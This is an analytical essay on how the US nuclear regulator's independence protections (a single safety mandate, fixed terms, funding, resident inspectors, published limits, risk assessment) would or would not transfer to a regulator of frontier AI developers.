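# Differences between nuclear power and AI that limit copying nuclear regulator design

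## What keeps a nuclear regulator independent

A nuclear safety regulator is the public body that decides whether a nuclear power plant may operate, inspects it while it runs and can order it to stop. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed and inspected civilian reactors since 1975. Most countries with reactors have a similar body, at some distance from the companies that run the plants and from the parts of government that want plants built. The regulator's protections are the legal and organisational rules that maintain this distance. Since 2023 politicians, legal scholars and people from AI companies have proposed a similar regulator for AI. But lawmakers shaped the protections around an unusual industry, in which a small number of licensees (firms that may operate only with the regulator's permission) run large machines at fixed sites,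 using physics that has changed little in decades.

### Capture and independence

The main danger to a regulator's independence is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. An agency may rely on the industry for information or recruits, and inspectors who spend years among a company's engineers may come to share their view of which risks matter. Governments also put pressure on regulators. *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, in Breakthrough Journal, describes the hard case as a project that somebody wants finished even though its safety evaluations are incomplete or unfavorable.

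The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed regulators' independence in 2016. Its report, *Being an Independent Regulator*, describes the aim as a balance between appropriate and undue influence in a regulator's daily dealings with ministries, industries and end-users. For example, it is appropriate for a legislature to set the regulator's goals in statute, but not for a minister to telephone about one plant's licence. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, has described an independent regulator more strictly, as "one who is free from industry and political influence" (quoted by the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group). Her definition is less usable because no regulator meets it literally. The president appoints the NRC's commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and as Breakthrough Journal points out, Congress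 and successive administrations have always had some influence over the agency.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2007) distinguishes institutional independence from adjudicative independence. Roughly, institutional independence concerns the regulator's standing within government, and adjudicative independence concerns its members' freedom to decide the case in front of them. Both are meant to keep decisions impartial.

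The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards. Its general safety requirements for governments, GSR Part 1, require a regulator to be effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from any organisation whose interests could unduly sway them. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17, 2003), by the agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, recommends putting the basic principles of independence in law and then applying systematic quality management to the regulator's own processes, since a regulator with a good statute can still make decisions badly.

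### The AEC and the split of 1974

The American protections are a reaction to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which lacked the most basic of them. Congress established the AEC in 1946 and rewrote the law in 1954 to open nuclear technology to private companies. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, the 1954 Act ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. It left the AEC responsible for continuing the weapons programme, promoting civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its radiation hazards.

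These jobs competed. The NRC's *Our History* says the AEC aimed to protect public health and safety without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry. *Containing the Atom*, an official NRC history, records that the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, which left less for safety.

During the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. Utilities were also ordering more and larger reactors. Bitter disputes followed over whether emergency core cooling (the system that floods an overheating reactor with water) would work, whether pressure vessels would hold, and how likely a major accident was. The AEC had to rule on these questions while it was also responsible for the industry's growth, so even a sound ruling in a plant's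 favour was open to suspicion. By 1974, according to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies, perhaps because of this suspicion.

President Gerald Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) on October 11, 1974. In section 2(c), Congress found it to be in the public interest to separate licensing and related regulation from the AEC's other functions and to give each side adequate technical resources. Section 104 abolished the AEC. The NRC received its licensing staff and powers, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and research. According to *Atomic Fission*, Wellock and Boyle's (2025) history of the breakup, both agencies began work on January 19, 1975, and the energy administration merged into the Department of Energy in 1977.

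Separating the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power did not by itself show its staff which risks to focus on. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. Until then, the NRC had put much less emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and severe accidents that begin with small equipment failures. The separation did not make the agency politically safe either. Wellock and Boyle recount that both the NRC and the Department of Energy had to survive efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

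### Eight protections and the facts behind them

Eight protections for a regulator's independence recur across the 1974 Act, the IAEA's standards and the Convention on Nuclear Safety (a 1994 treaty), or in surrounding practice. Each depends on some fact about nuclear power that the drafters had little reason to write down.

**A single safety mandate** protects a regulator's independence, and the AEC lacked one. Article 8 of the Convention, reproduced by the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC 2020), obliges each state to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator and any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. A commissioner whose only task is safety has no growth target to trade against it. This arrangement works if lawmakers can give the other tasks to another body. They could do so for nuclear power because they could divide responsibilities by physical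 installation and use. They left weapons work outside the NRC, for instance, while section 202 of the 1974 Act puts a new government demonstration reactor under the NRC when it runs as part of a utility's power system or is meant to show that the design suits commercial use.

The mandate can still erode. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to state in its mission that licensing should not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear technology. This clause resembles the balance that the AEC was trying to strike. But the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy goes too far in seeing it as a return of the conflict that brought down the AEC, because it gives the NRC no duty to make the industry grow.

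**Fixed-term appointments with removal protection** help shield the regulator's decision-makers. In section 201, the U.S. Congress gave the NRC five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, and each serves a five-year term. The first members had staggered terms of one to five years, so that one seat would open each year and no president could quickly fill them all. The president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and members may hold no other job. Members decide by majority vote, and each has full access to information related to their work.

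A president can still change who runs the agency day to day without dismissing anyone, because a member holds the chairmanship only "during the pleasure of the President" and the chairman supervises the staff, distributes their work and controls spending. Staggered terms suit a field that changes slowly, because what a commissioner learns about reactor safety in the first year is still useful in the fifth. The rule on removing commissioners depends on constitutional law and hardly at all on technology, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals has put it in doubt for both nuclear and AI regulators.

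**Assured funding** matters because whoever sets a regulator's budget can use it to punish the regulator for its decisions. The Convention requires adequate financial resources for the regulator, which is weaker than requiring assured funding. In a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, across many industries, the OECD found that 88% received their money through annual allocations, which can raise the risk of undue influence. The NRC's budget is also annual, although its licensees repay most of it in fees. Under the 1974 Act, only the full commission can revise budget estimates or distribute funds among major programmes, which limits what a chairman can do alone. Stable funding is easiest to arrange when the regulator's work is predictable and the fee payers are few, solvent and long-lived. Nuclear power meets these conditions because a reactor sells electricity for decades and needs oversight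 throughout.

**In-house expertise** lets a regulator check a licensee's claims itself. Section 205 set up an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which may conduct or contract for research the NRC considers necessary for licensing. Other federal agencies must supply research services on request, at the NRC's expense. The Act also transferred staff from the AEC to do "confirmatory assessment", research that tests what an applicant has submitted. This was possible because the government had built the first reactors and owned laboratories full of nuclear engineers, so the NRC could find competent scientists who had never worked for a utility. A regulator in a field that private firms built would start without that pool of experts.

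**The power to refuse or suspend a licence** makes the rest effective. Article 7 of the Convention, as reproduced in the Cypriot legal database CyLaw, requires a licensing system, a ban on operating without a licence, and enforcement that includes suspending, modifying or revoking licences. The applicant bears the burden of proof and cannot sell electricity without a licence. Licensing works only if there is a clear point, before the danger begins, when someone has to ask permission. Nuclear construction provides one, because a plant takes years to build and nobody can build one unnoticed. An order to stop must also go to someone who controls the hazard. A reactor is in one place, and the operator who receives the order controls all of it, although the fuel needs cooling long after shutdown.

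**Resident inspection** puts the regulator's own employees at the plant full time. The NRC does this at operating reactors, which goes further than the Convention, which asks only for "a system of regulatory inspection and assessment". A resident inspector can walk through the control room, watch a repair or read a logbook on the day of an event, so the regulator depends less on what the licensee chooses to report. Close daily contact also creates some risk of capture. The NRC can staff every site because the United States has only a few dozen, and being on site is informative because most of what can go wrong at a plant happens there.

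**Published technical standards** protect a decision by making departures from the rule visible. If the limit is public, an official who waives it for a favoured plant has to explain why, and a subordinate under pressure can cite it. The Act now requires the NRC's reactor office to maintain guidance for efficient, timely and predictable reviews, and to obtain the commission's approval where the guidance involves policy. Standards can be useful even when people disagree about them. The NRC concedes that its radiation limits were "perpetual sources of debate" because scientists disagreed about the effects of low doses, but inspectors could still measure a dose. The behaviour of steel, water and uranium also did not change between one edition of a rule and the next. Probabilistic risk assessment, which uses equipment failure rates to calculate how often accidents should occur, depends on this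 stability.

**Foreign peer review** exposes a regulator to critics who are independent of its government and industry. States that are party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety write national reports for one another to review. The American report covers the regulatory body, siting, design, emergency planning and other topics, and the NRC includes a section written by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety organisation. The IAEA also sends teams of foreign regulators to states that invite them. IAEA (2024), a review of the United Kingdom, has a section on how the government established the regulator and secured its independence. Reviewers cannot force anyone to act, so their influence comes from embarrassment and professional respect.

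Peer review works only if countries have comparable machines and are willing to show them to each other. Even in the nuclear field, that willingness has limits. Jeffrey Ding's study of American safety cooperation with Russia and China found that help with the more complex safety and security technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information (summarised in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

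The eight depend on one another. A regulator with a fixed budget but no engineers would be independent but lack technical knowledge, and even excellent engineers could only give advice if the regulator had no power to withhold a licence. Safety also depends on institutions other than the regulator. *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, by the IAEA's safety group, treats national safety as a matter of "institutional strength in depth", which requires a strong industry and strong outside stakeholders as well as a strong regulator.

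### Proposals for an AI counterpart

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI in 2023. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) discusses his proposal alongside the UN Secretary-General's call for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a nuclear-style regulator in June 2026, and a former OpenAI safety lead did the same in October.

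Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal rulemaking in the Obama White House, starts from the NRC in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) and proposes a commission of about five members with a chair, because a group deliberates better and brings in more perspectives. In principle, he would make the commission independent to reduce political pressure, but Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to do that now. He suggests that the president might instead publicly promise to respect removal protection, though no court could enforce that promise. The commission would investigate, demand periodic reports from AI companies, make rules, impose civil penalties, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

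Sunstein is much less certain about the features that most distinguish the NRC. He writes that the proposed AI commission "might" license AI companies and that they "might" fund it, but adds each time that the matter is not clear. His sixteen notes, which he calls preliminary and tentative, don't mention resident inspectors or a research office. They also raise a possible duty to consult the Secretary of Defense in certain cases, which is hard to reconcile with a single safety mandate. Sunstein borrows the NRC's form and investigative powers but leaves open whether anyone would need permission before training or releasing a model.

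Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, use nuclear history to argue in the other direction. Their article *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) praises the 1954 Act for placing private nuclear development under a single federal regulator that encouraged it, and calls for similarly clear and central rules for AI so that the United States can stay ahead of China. The 1954 framework did produce a commercial industry, but it also created the conflict between encouraging and regulating that industry for which Congress abolished the AEC twenty years later. Anyone who copies that model has to explain how an AI agency would avoid the same outcome.

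### Whether the differences spoil the comparison

Many writers think the whole comparison between nuclear technology and AI is misleading. Klyman and Piliero grant that bombs and AI models both need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs, advanced chips for AI), but argue that the important similarities end there. AI is a general-purpose technology developed by dozens of firms in many countries. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. No technical line divides peaceful from harmful systems, since a model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help someone make a nerve agent. Once a model is openly released, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safety training. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments would do better with norms of behaviour, compulsory risk assessments and controls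 on computing hardware.

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, responds to this kind of criticism in a review of 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz sorted them into four groups: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz found that much of this work does not depend on close similarity between the two technologies. Some of it borrows concepts such as deterrence, and some revives bold proposals from the 1940s to widen the range of options under discussion. Other works offer warnings, and there the differences are useful because they can show why a policy that succeeded for nuclear technology would probably fail for AI.

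The works on domestic regulation are fairly new, and Hatz judges them quite optimistic. Several take the NRC or the Federal Aviation Administration as a possible blueprint and recommend one external oversight body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise. One proposal would require developers to show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds, as nuclear licensees must. Yet these works also tend to recommend adapting existing regulatory designs rather than copying them, citing the opacity of AI models, technology companies' control over them, the ambiguity of safety goals and the sensitivity of the information involved. One suggested adaptation would have private auditors conduct governance and security audits under public oversight, and reserve the most safety-critical model evaluations for public bodies.

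The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hatz defends the comparison as a source of ideas and warnings, but accepts that transferring a policy directly would require the two domains to be closely similar. A literal proposal for an NRC for AI would be a direct transfer, so Hatz's defence does not cover it. The critics focus mostly on nuclear weapons and the treaties that contain them, and some of their objections are weaker when applied to a power-plant regulator. For example, they object that private companies lead AI development, but private companies also own most American reactors, and the NRC has regulated them for half a century. Other objections still apply fully, above all that AI has many developers, that models are easy to copy, and that no line separates civil from military uses.

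It is more precise to judge the analogy one protection at a time than as a whole. For each protection, the questions are what it needs in order to work, whether AI meets that condition, and how much of the protection remains if it does not. Often, part of it will remain. This approach also separates technological failures from legal and political ones. If a court struck down removal protection for the NRC's own members, an AI commission could be weakened too, but not because AI differs from nuclear power. Resident inspection, by contrast, depends on the technology because it requires the hazard to be at a particular site. An inspector could enter an AI company's offices and data centres, but the model may also be running on machines that the company does not own.

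## Few fixed plants against many developers, copies and users

Licensing and resident inspection both depend on the NRC knowing which reactors exist, where each one is and which company is responsible for it. The United States has about 94 operating power reactors at 54 plants, and the list changes slowly. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), 13 reactors have closed since 2000 and four have started or restarted. A list of the leading AI companies would be shorter than the list of reactors, but nobody could list every copy of a model that anyone can download.

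### Licences and resident inspectors

A reactor licence covers a particular facility, so the NRC does not have to search for working reactors. Under its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual that took effect in July, routine inspection starts when the agency issues an operating licence and ends when the company certifies that the plant has shut down permanently.

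Before the resident programme, inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, an early review of the programme. In June 1974 officials began a two-year trial in which two inspectors, based at or near the plants, covered four sites. After a study in 1977, the commissioners approved the programme and began sending resident inspectors to 20 sites. The NRC dates the programme's launch to 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident.

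The manual now calls for two residents at sites with one or two reactors and three at sites with three. At least one should be there every working day, and a site should not go more than three working days in a row without cover. Inspectors must also work at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the company cannot predict. Residents keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget and much of the agency shuts down. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

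A picture guide from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority shows an American resident inspector's morning. The inspector passes through the security checkpoint, asks the control room operators about the state of the plant, attends the company's planning meeting and reports to the NRC's regional office. Residents also read logbooks and watch repairs and tests, and they may ask employees about safety concerns or check whether the company has fixed the problems in its own records. They see only a small sample of the plant's activity, which they choose by risk, partly using the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. The company cannot be sure which job they will watch.

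Because this closeness could lead to capture, the NRC discourages residents from socialising with plant employees and makes them disclose earlier relationships. A resident may stay at one plant for at most ten years, and should normally spend at least four years elsewhere before returning. The limit was seven years until September 2025, when the commissioners raised it because the posts were hard to fill, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). To keep residents at certain fuel factories objective, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

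### The cuts of 2026

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with others from 2025 and the security programme, cut routine inspection by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) gives the new total as 1,245 hours a year for a typical site, down from about 2,000. Inspectors will do some of the work remotely where documents and interviews are enough.

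Security inspection fell further, from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nuclear News also reports that by 2028 the companies will run the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, and the NRC will observe these drills instead of leading them.

NRC staff justified the cuts with 25 years of data. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. These figures are good evidence that the plants run better, but weaker evidence that they need fewer inspections, since inspection may be one of the reasons for the improvement. The staff also concede that they cannot calculate exactly how many hours of inspection are needed. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors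 "have found stuff the plants did not find". In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

Each plant kept its two resident inspectors through all this, because the NRC staff assumed from the start that they would be there. But that assumption covers only today's large reactors, and the NRC has not decided whether the next generation needs resident inspectors at all. If companies build small reactors in large numbers, nuclear regulators will also face the problem of too many sites.

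### Counting AI developers, deployers and copies

Few companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American ones at five to ten, and narrower definitions give three to six. A reactor stays at one site, but a developer may train a model in its own data centre or one rented from a cloud company, then run it in many others. The company is therefore easy to find, but the hazard is spread across several sites, some of which belong to other companies.

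Far more firms adapt these models or build products on them. No register of such firms exists, and regulating all of them would affect most of the economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments and risk plans from companies whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services, with an exemption for small businesses. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

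Anyone can also copy, alter and run open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, held more than two million by the end of 2025. That figure counts uploads, many of which are small models or slightly altered versions of others. The number of copies in use is unknown, because people can run a downloaded model without any further contact with the publisher.

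Critics of licensing often say that AI is too diffuse for it. Klyman and Piliero, for example, object that dozens of firms in many countries develop AI. The critics are right about deployers and private copies, but the most capable models come from at most ten American companies, compared with 54 nuclear plants. This comparison slightly overstates how concentrated AI development is relative to nuclear power, because some nuclear companies own several plants. It also leaves out foreign developers. Even so, ten companies are few enough for a regulator to know each of them well.

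### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as entities. The usual alternative is to regulate each model above some threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gained much of its ability from reasoning at length before it answered. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

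The threshold is also hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing that generated artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. Companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. Regulating models that have dangerous abilities does not help either, because a developer that would face new duties if it found such an ability has a reason not to look.

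Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative wording, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and a legislator with no technical training can understand it. The approach also covers dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method, an employee sabotaging a safety system, or a company quietly abolishing an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and contrast it with medicines. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

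A reactor licence ties a company to a specific machine, and the regulator can inspect both. An entity rule for AI applies to the company but isn't tied to a particular AI system. I think this is the best available substitute, but it covers companies according to their spending, which measures size and only roughly measures danger.

A company that copies a leading developer's methods may reach similar abilities for much less than $1 billion, and the legislature would then have to lower that threshold to cover more firms.

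### Published weights and internal models

An entity rule can control an open-weight model only until the developer publishes it. Before then, the developer holds the copies, and a licensing authority could review the model and refuse permission to release it. After publication, no single operator can carry out an order to stop. Suspending the developer's licence might prevent its next model, but every downloaded copy of the last one would still work.

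The regulator may also not know that a model exists if its developer never releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this problem in the EU's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and a federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a working model inside the company, can be riskier than public release because employees often use versions without the usual refusals and may let a model change code or start training runs. Users, outside researchers and journalists produce evidence about a released model whether or not the company cooperates, but they produce none about an internal model.

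Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives an example from 2026. A week after GPT-6 Astra surprised the public, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally on famous math problems.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator can demand information once it knows that the law covers a company or system, but the company holds the facts needed to establish this. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would need to know whom to ask. Its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system left the developer's custody.

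California and New York require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Regulators have no independent means of checking these summaries. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. New York makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they are running. In Europe, the detailed reports are due when a developer places a model on the market.

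A federal executive order of 2026, EO 14409, also depends on release. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) explains that the order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before the first outside partners receive them. A company that keeps a model to itself may never reach that point. The NRC avoids this problem because it has inspectors at the plant before anything goes wrong. An AI regulator with standing access to a named company could do something similar, since it could ask what the company was running without already knowing about a particular model.

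### Continuous supervision without a desk on site

Inspectors would not need to live near the office to have such access. Living nearby helps at a reactor because much of the evidence is physical, such as a leak, a noise or a valve in the wrong position. An inspector at an AI company would mostly read screens, and could read many of them remotely.

Some advocates of AI supervision treat stationing inspectors on site as one form of continuous supervision, in which a regulator assigns a team to one firm and gives the team standing access to the firm's information. Their main model is banking. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, tends to keep staff in the banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to. Both the Office and the British regulators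 can demand documents and question employees between scheduled examinations.

One argument for continuous supervision of AI developers is that companies learn to satisfy a fixed set of reports, so supervisors need to be able to ask for something unexpected. Another is that large developers are complicated, and a team that studies one for years will understand it better than a visitor. Danger may also arise between releases, while a company uses a new model in its own research. This supervision is expensive, which limits it to industries with few firms and very damaging accidents. Frontier AI appears to meet both conditions.

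The argument against giving inspectors a desk at an AI company is convincing, with some exceptions. A worried employee may find it easier to talk to an inspector in the corridor than to write to an agency. Tests that need full access to a model's weights are also safer on the company's premises, because any copy kept elsewhere could also be stolen.

Much of what a resident does at a reactor has a counterpart at a developer:

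| At a reactor | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Control-room displays | A live list of training runs and models in use, including internal ones |
| Operators' logbooks | Logs of what models did and which systems they could change |
| Watching a pump test | Repeating a safety test and reading the full transcripts |
| Records of faults and repairs | Security incidents, monitoring alerts and what staff did about them |
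| Unannounced night visits | Unannounced requests for records or interviews |

The weakness of supervising through logs is that they may be incomplete. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant who doubts a logbook can go and look at the pump, but a supervisor reading an AI company's logs depends on the company to have recorded and shared everything. The supervisor could partly check the logs by comparing the chip-hours the company used or paid for with the training runs and models it declared. The company would need to explain a large gap, but a small model doing something dangerous could go unnoticed within the ordinary variation.

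Continuous supervision also makes capture more likely. Supervisors have wide discretion and work largely in secret because firms share sensitive information in confidence. Bank regulators have remedies, such as moving staff to another firm every few years, making them wait before joining a firm they supervised, and examining the same question at several firms at once. Rotation is harder in AI because there are so few developers. A nuclear inspector can move among 54 plants whose operators have little to hide from one another, but an AI supervisor would move to a direct competitor, knowing the first company's methods.

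### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026 several people proposed putting outsiders inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". According to FAS, this included embedding independent evaluators in the laboratories and coordinating safety standards across developers and governments.

Leicht's more detailed proposal would place a few people from an independent testing organisation inside each developer, where they would read its internal messages and logs and ask executives for interviews. They would investigate incidents and could contact the government directly. At present outside evaluators come only when a developer invites them, and Leicht complains that in one case they had six days to find out what had happened.

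Leicht gives four reasons for using private organisations. The government lacks the expertise, and private evaluators have more. Federal departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, so a team in the losing department could lose its role. Evaluators already have working relationships with the developers' safety staff. Finally, he thinks putting government officials inside private companies is too intrusive, and wants some distance between the government and the companies.

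Leicht accepts that the third reason is also a danger, because evaluators who get on well with their hosts may be slow to criticise them. He expects this to improve once the government requires access, because evaluators will no longer depend on an invitation. He also suggests rotating evaluators and building up more organisations. He still calls capture an open problem and thinks the government would have to oversee the evaluators.

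These evaluators would also be less independent than a resident inspector in another way. An NRC resident reports to a regulator with its own legal powers. Leicht's evaluators could order nothing themselves, and until Congress passed a law, the system would depend on telephone calls from the White House. If a political adviser decides which incidents to investigate, the evaluators may be independent of the company but still depend on the president's staff. Leicht acknowledges that the arrangement is objectionable but defends it as the only one likely to be available soon. It could give the government information quickly, but it would not protect safety decisions from political pressure.

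### A staffing example

Suppose an AI supervisor covers ten developers, the top of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range, with a team of ten at each. It would need 100 people, about two-thirds of the number of resident inspectors the NRC had in 2022. If each person spends 900 hours a year on direct inspection and the rest of their time on preparation, reports and training, each developer would receive 9,000 hours of inspection a year, about seven times what a typical nuclear site will receive after the 2026 cuts.

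Developers are also bigger than plants. A plant with 700 employees and two resident inspectors would have one inspector for every 350 workers, while a developer with 5,000 employees and a team of ten supervisors would have one for every 500. Teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would raise the total to between 150 and 200 supervisors and bring the ratio close to the nuclear one. Finding people who can do the work would be harder than paying for the posts, but a staff of that size is ordinary for a national regulator.

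If the same 100 people each worked 220 days a year, they could carry out 22,000 one-day inspections a year and would need about 90 years to inspect each of the two million models on Hugging Face once. A sensible regulator would ignore most of these models. If one in a thousand were capable enough to matter, the team could inspect all 2,000 in about a month.

Private copies do not shrink in this way. If 100,000 people and firms each ran one of those models on their own machines, the regulator would need 200,000 resident inspectors to post two with each, as the NRC does at its smaller sites. It would first have to find the machines. Copies do have the advantage of starting out identical, so a test of a published model holds for every unaltered copy, whereas two reactors of the same design can differ greatly in their maintenance.

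## Stable physics against capabilities that change within months

A test of one AI model applies to every unaltered copy, but it becomes less useful once the developer replaces the model. Nuclear evidence stays useful for much longer. Most American reactors have already run for more than 40 years, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Records of how often a type of pump failed in the 1990s still help engineers predict how often it will fail now. Because such evidence stays relevant, the NRC can publish lasting numerical limits.

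### Why a published limit resists pressure

NRC rules for today's common reactors require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in a calculated accident. Suppose a company wants approval for a new kind of fuel, and a senator calls the NRC to support the application. If the calculation gives 2,250°F, anyone who wants to help the company has to change the rule or grant a written exemption. If the rule only required "adequate" emergency cooling, an engineer who objected would have to defend a personal judgement against people with more power.

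American radiation rules limit workers to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year and also require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which is a matter of judgement. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the second requirement while keeping the dose limits. Inspectors would no longer have to argue about what is reasonable, which would make their decisions easier to defend. But the requirement also pushes companies to keep doses well below the limit, which a fixed limit alone gives them no reason to do.

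The proposal is also less fixed than it looks. The Senate Appropriations Committee pointed out that it would let companies average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, request higher limits for the public. Officials would again have to make judgements under pressure when deciding on those requests.

Vague terms cause similar trouble in licensing. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's review of a small reactor designed by NuScale. The rules did not clearly define a "credible" event, so the NRC and NuScale spent time debating which events the design had to withstand.

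Clear rules can also give a false sense of security. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that before the 2011 Fukushima accident, officials and companies in Japan followed formal procedures while overlooking safety problems they found uncomfortable.

A published limit protects the official who applies it more than it protects the people who write it. Stable physics makes a lasting rule possible, but politicians can still replace it. Reactor physics did not change in 2025, yet the NRC is revising 47 regulations through 27 rulemakings under Executive Order 14300, which also increased White House control over the agency.

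### Calculating the chance of an accident

For rare accidents, the NRC relies partly on probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst builds an event tree by starting with a fault, listing the equipment that should contain it, and multiplying the probabilities along each path.

Take a reactor that loses its connection to the electricity grid. It shuts down, but the fuel still produces heat and the main cooling pumps need power. The numbers here are round ones for illustration:

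1. The plant loses grid power 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years.
2. Two diesel generators should then start. Each fails one time in 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 2,500 (0.0004). But bad fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both at once, so the analyst uses 0.002.
3. The plant therefore loses all its main power 0.04 × 0.002 = 0.00008 times a year.
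4. A pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can cool the core until its control batteries run down. It works 95% of the time.

The outcome then depends on when grid power returns.

| Steam-driven pump | Grid power | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.95) | Returns within 8 hours (0.9) | Core safe | 0.0000684 |
| Works (0.95) | Returns too late (0.1) | Core damage | 0.0000076 |
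| Fails (0.05) | Returns within 1 hour (0.5) | Core safe | 0.0000020 |
| Fails (0.05) | Returns too late (0.5) | Core damage | 0.0000020 |

The two core-damage paths add up to 0.0000096 a year, or about once in 104,000 years. The analyst repeats the exercise for pipe breaks, fires, floods, earthquakes and other faults, and adds the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC's benchmark for that frequency is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and it has a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early. In the imaginary plant, one kind of fault accounts for about a tenth of the first benchmark. The NRC uses these benchmarks to judge designs and changes, and a plant does not automatically lose its licence for exceeding one.

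Most of the risk in this example comes from one cause disabling both generators. If the failures were independent, core damage would be one-fifth as likely. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

The failure rates come from experience. If operators test two generators at each of 94 reactors once a month, they record 2,256 attempted starts a year, and a failure rate of 1 in 50 would give about 45 failures. Ten years of tests give a good estimate, provided that the generators and their maintenance stay roughly the same. Engineers have to correct the estimate for ageing, but they do not have to make a new one from scratch each year.

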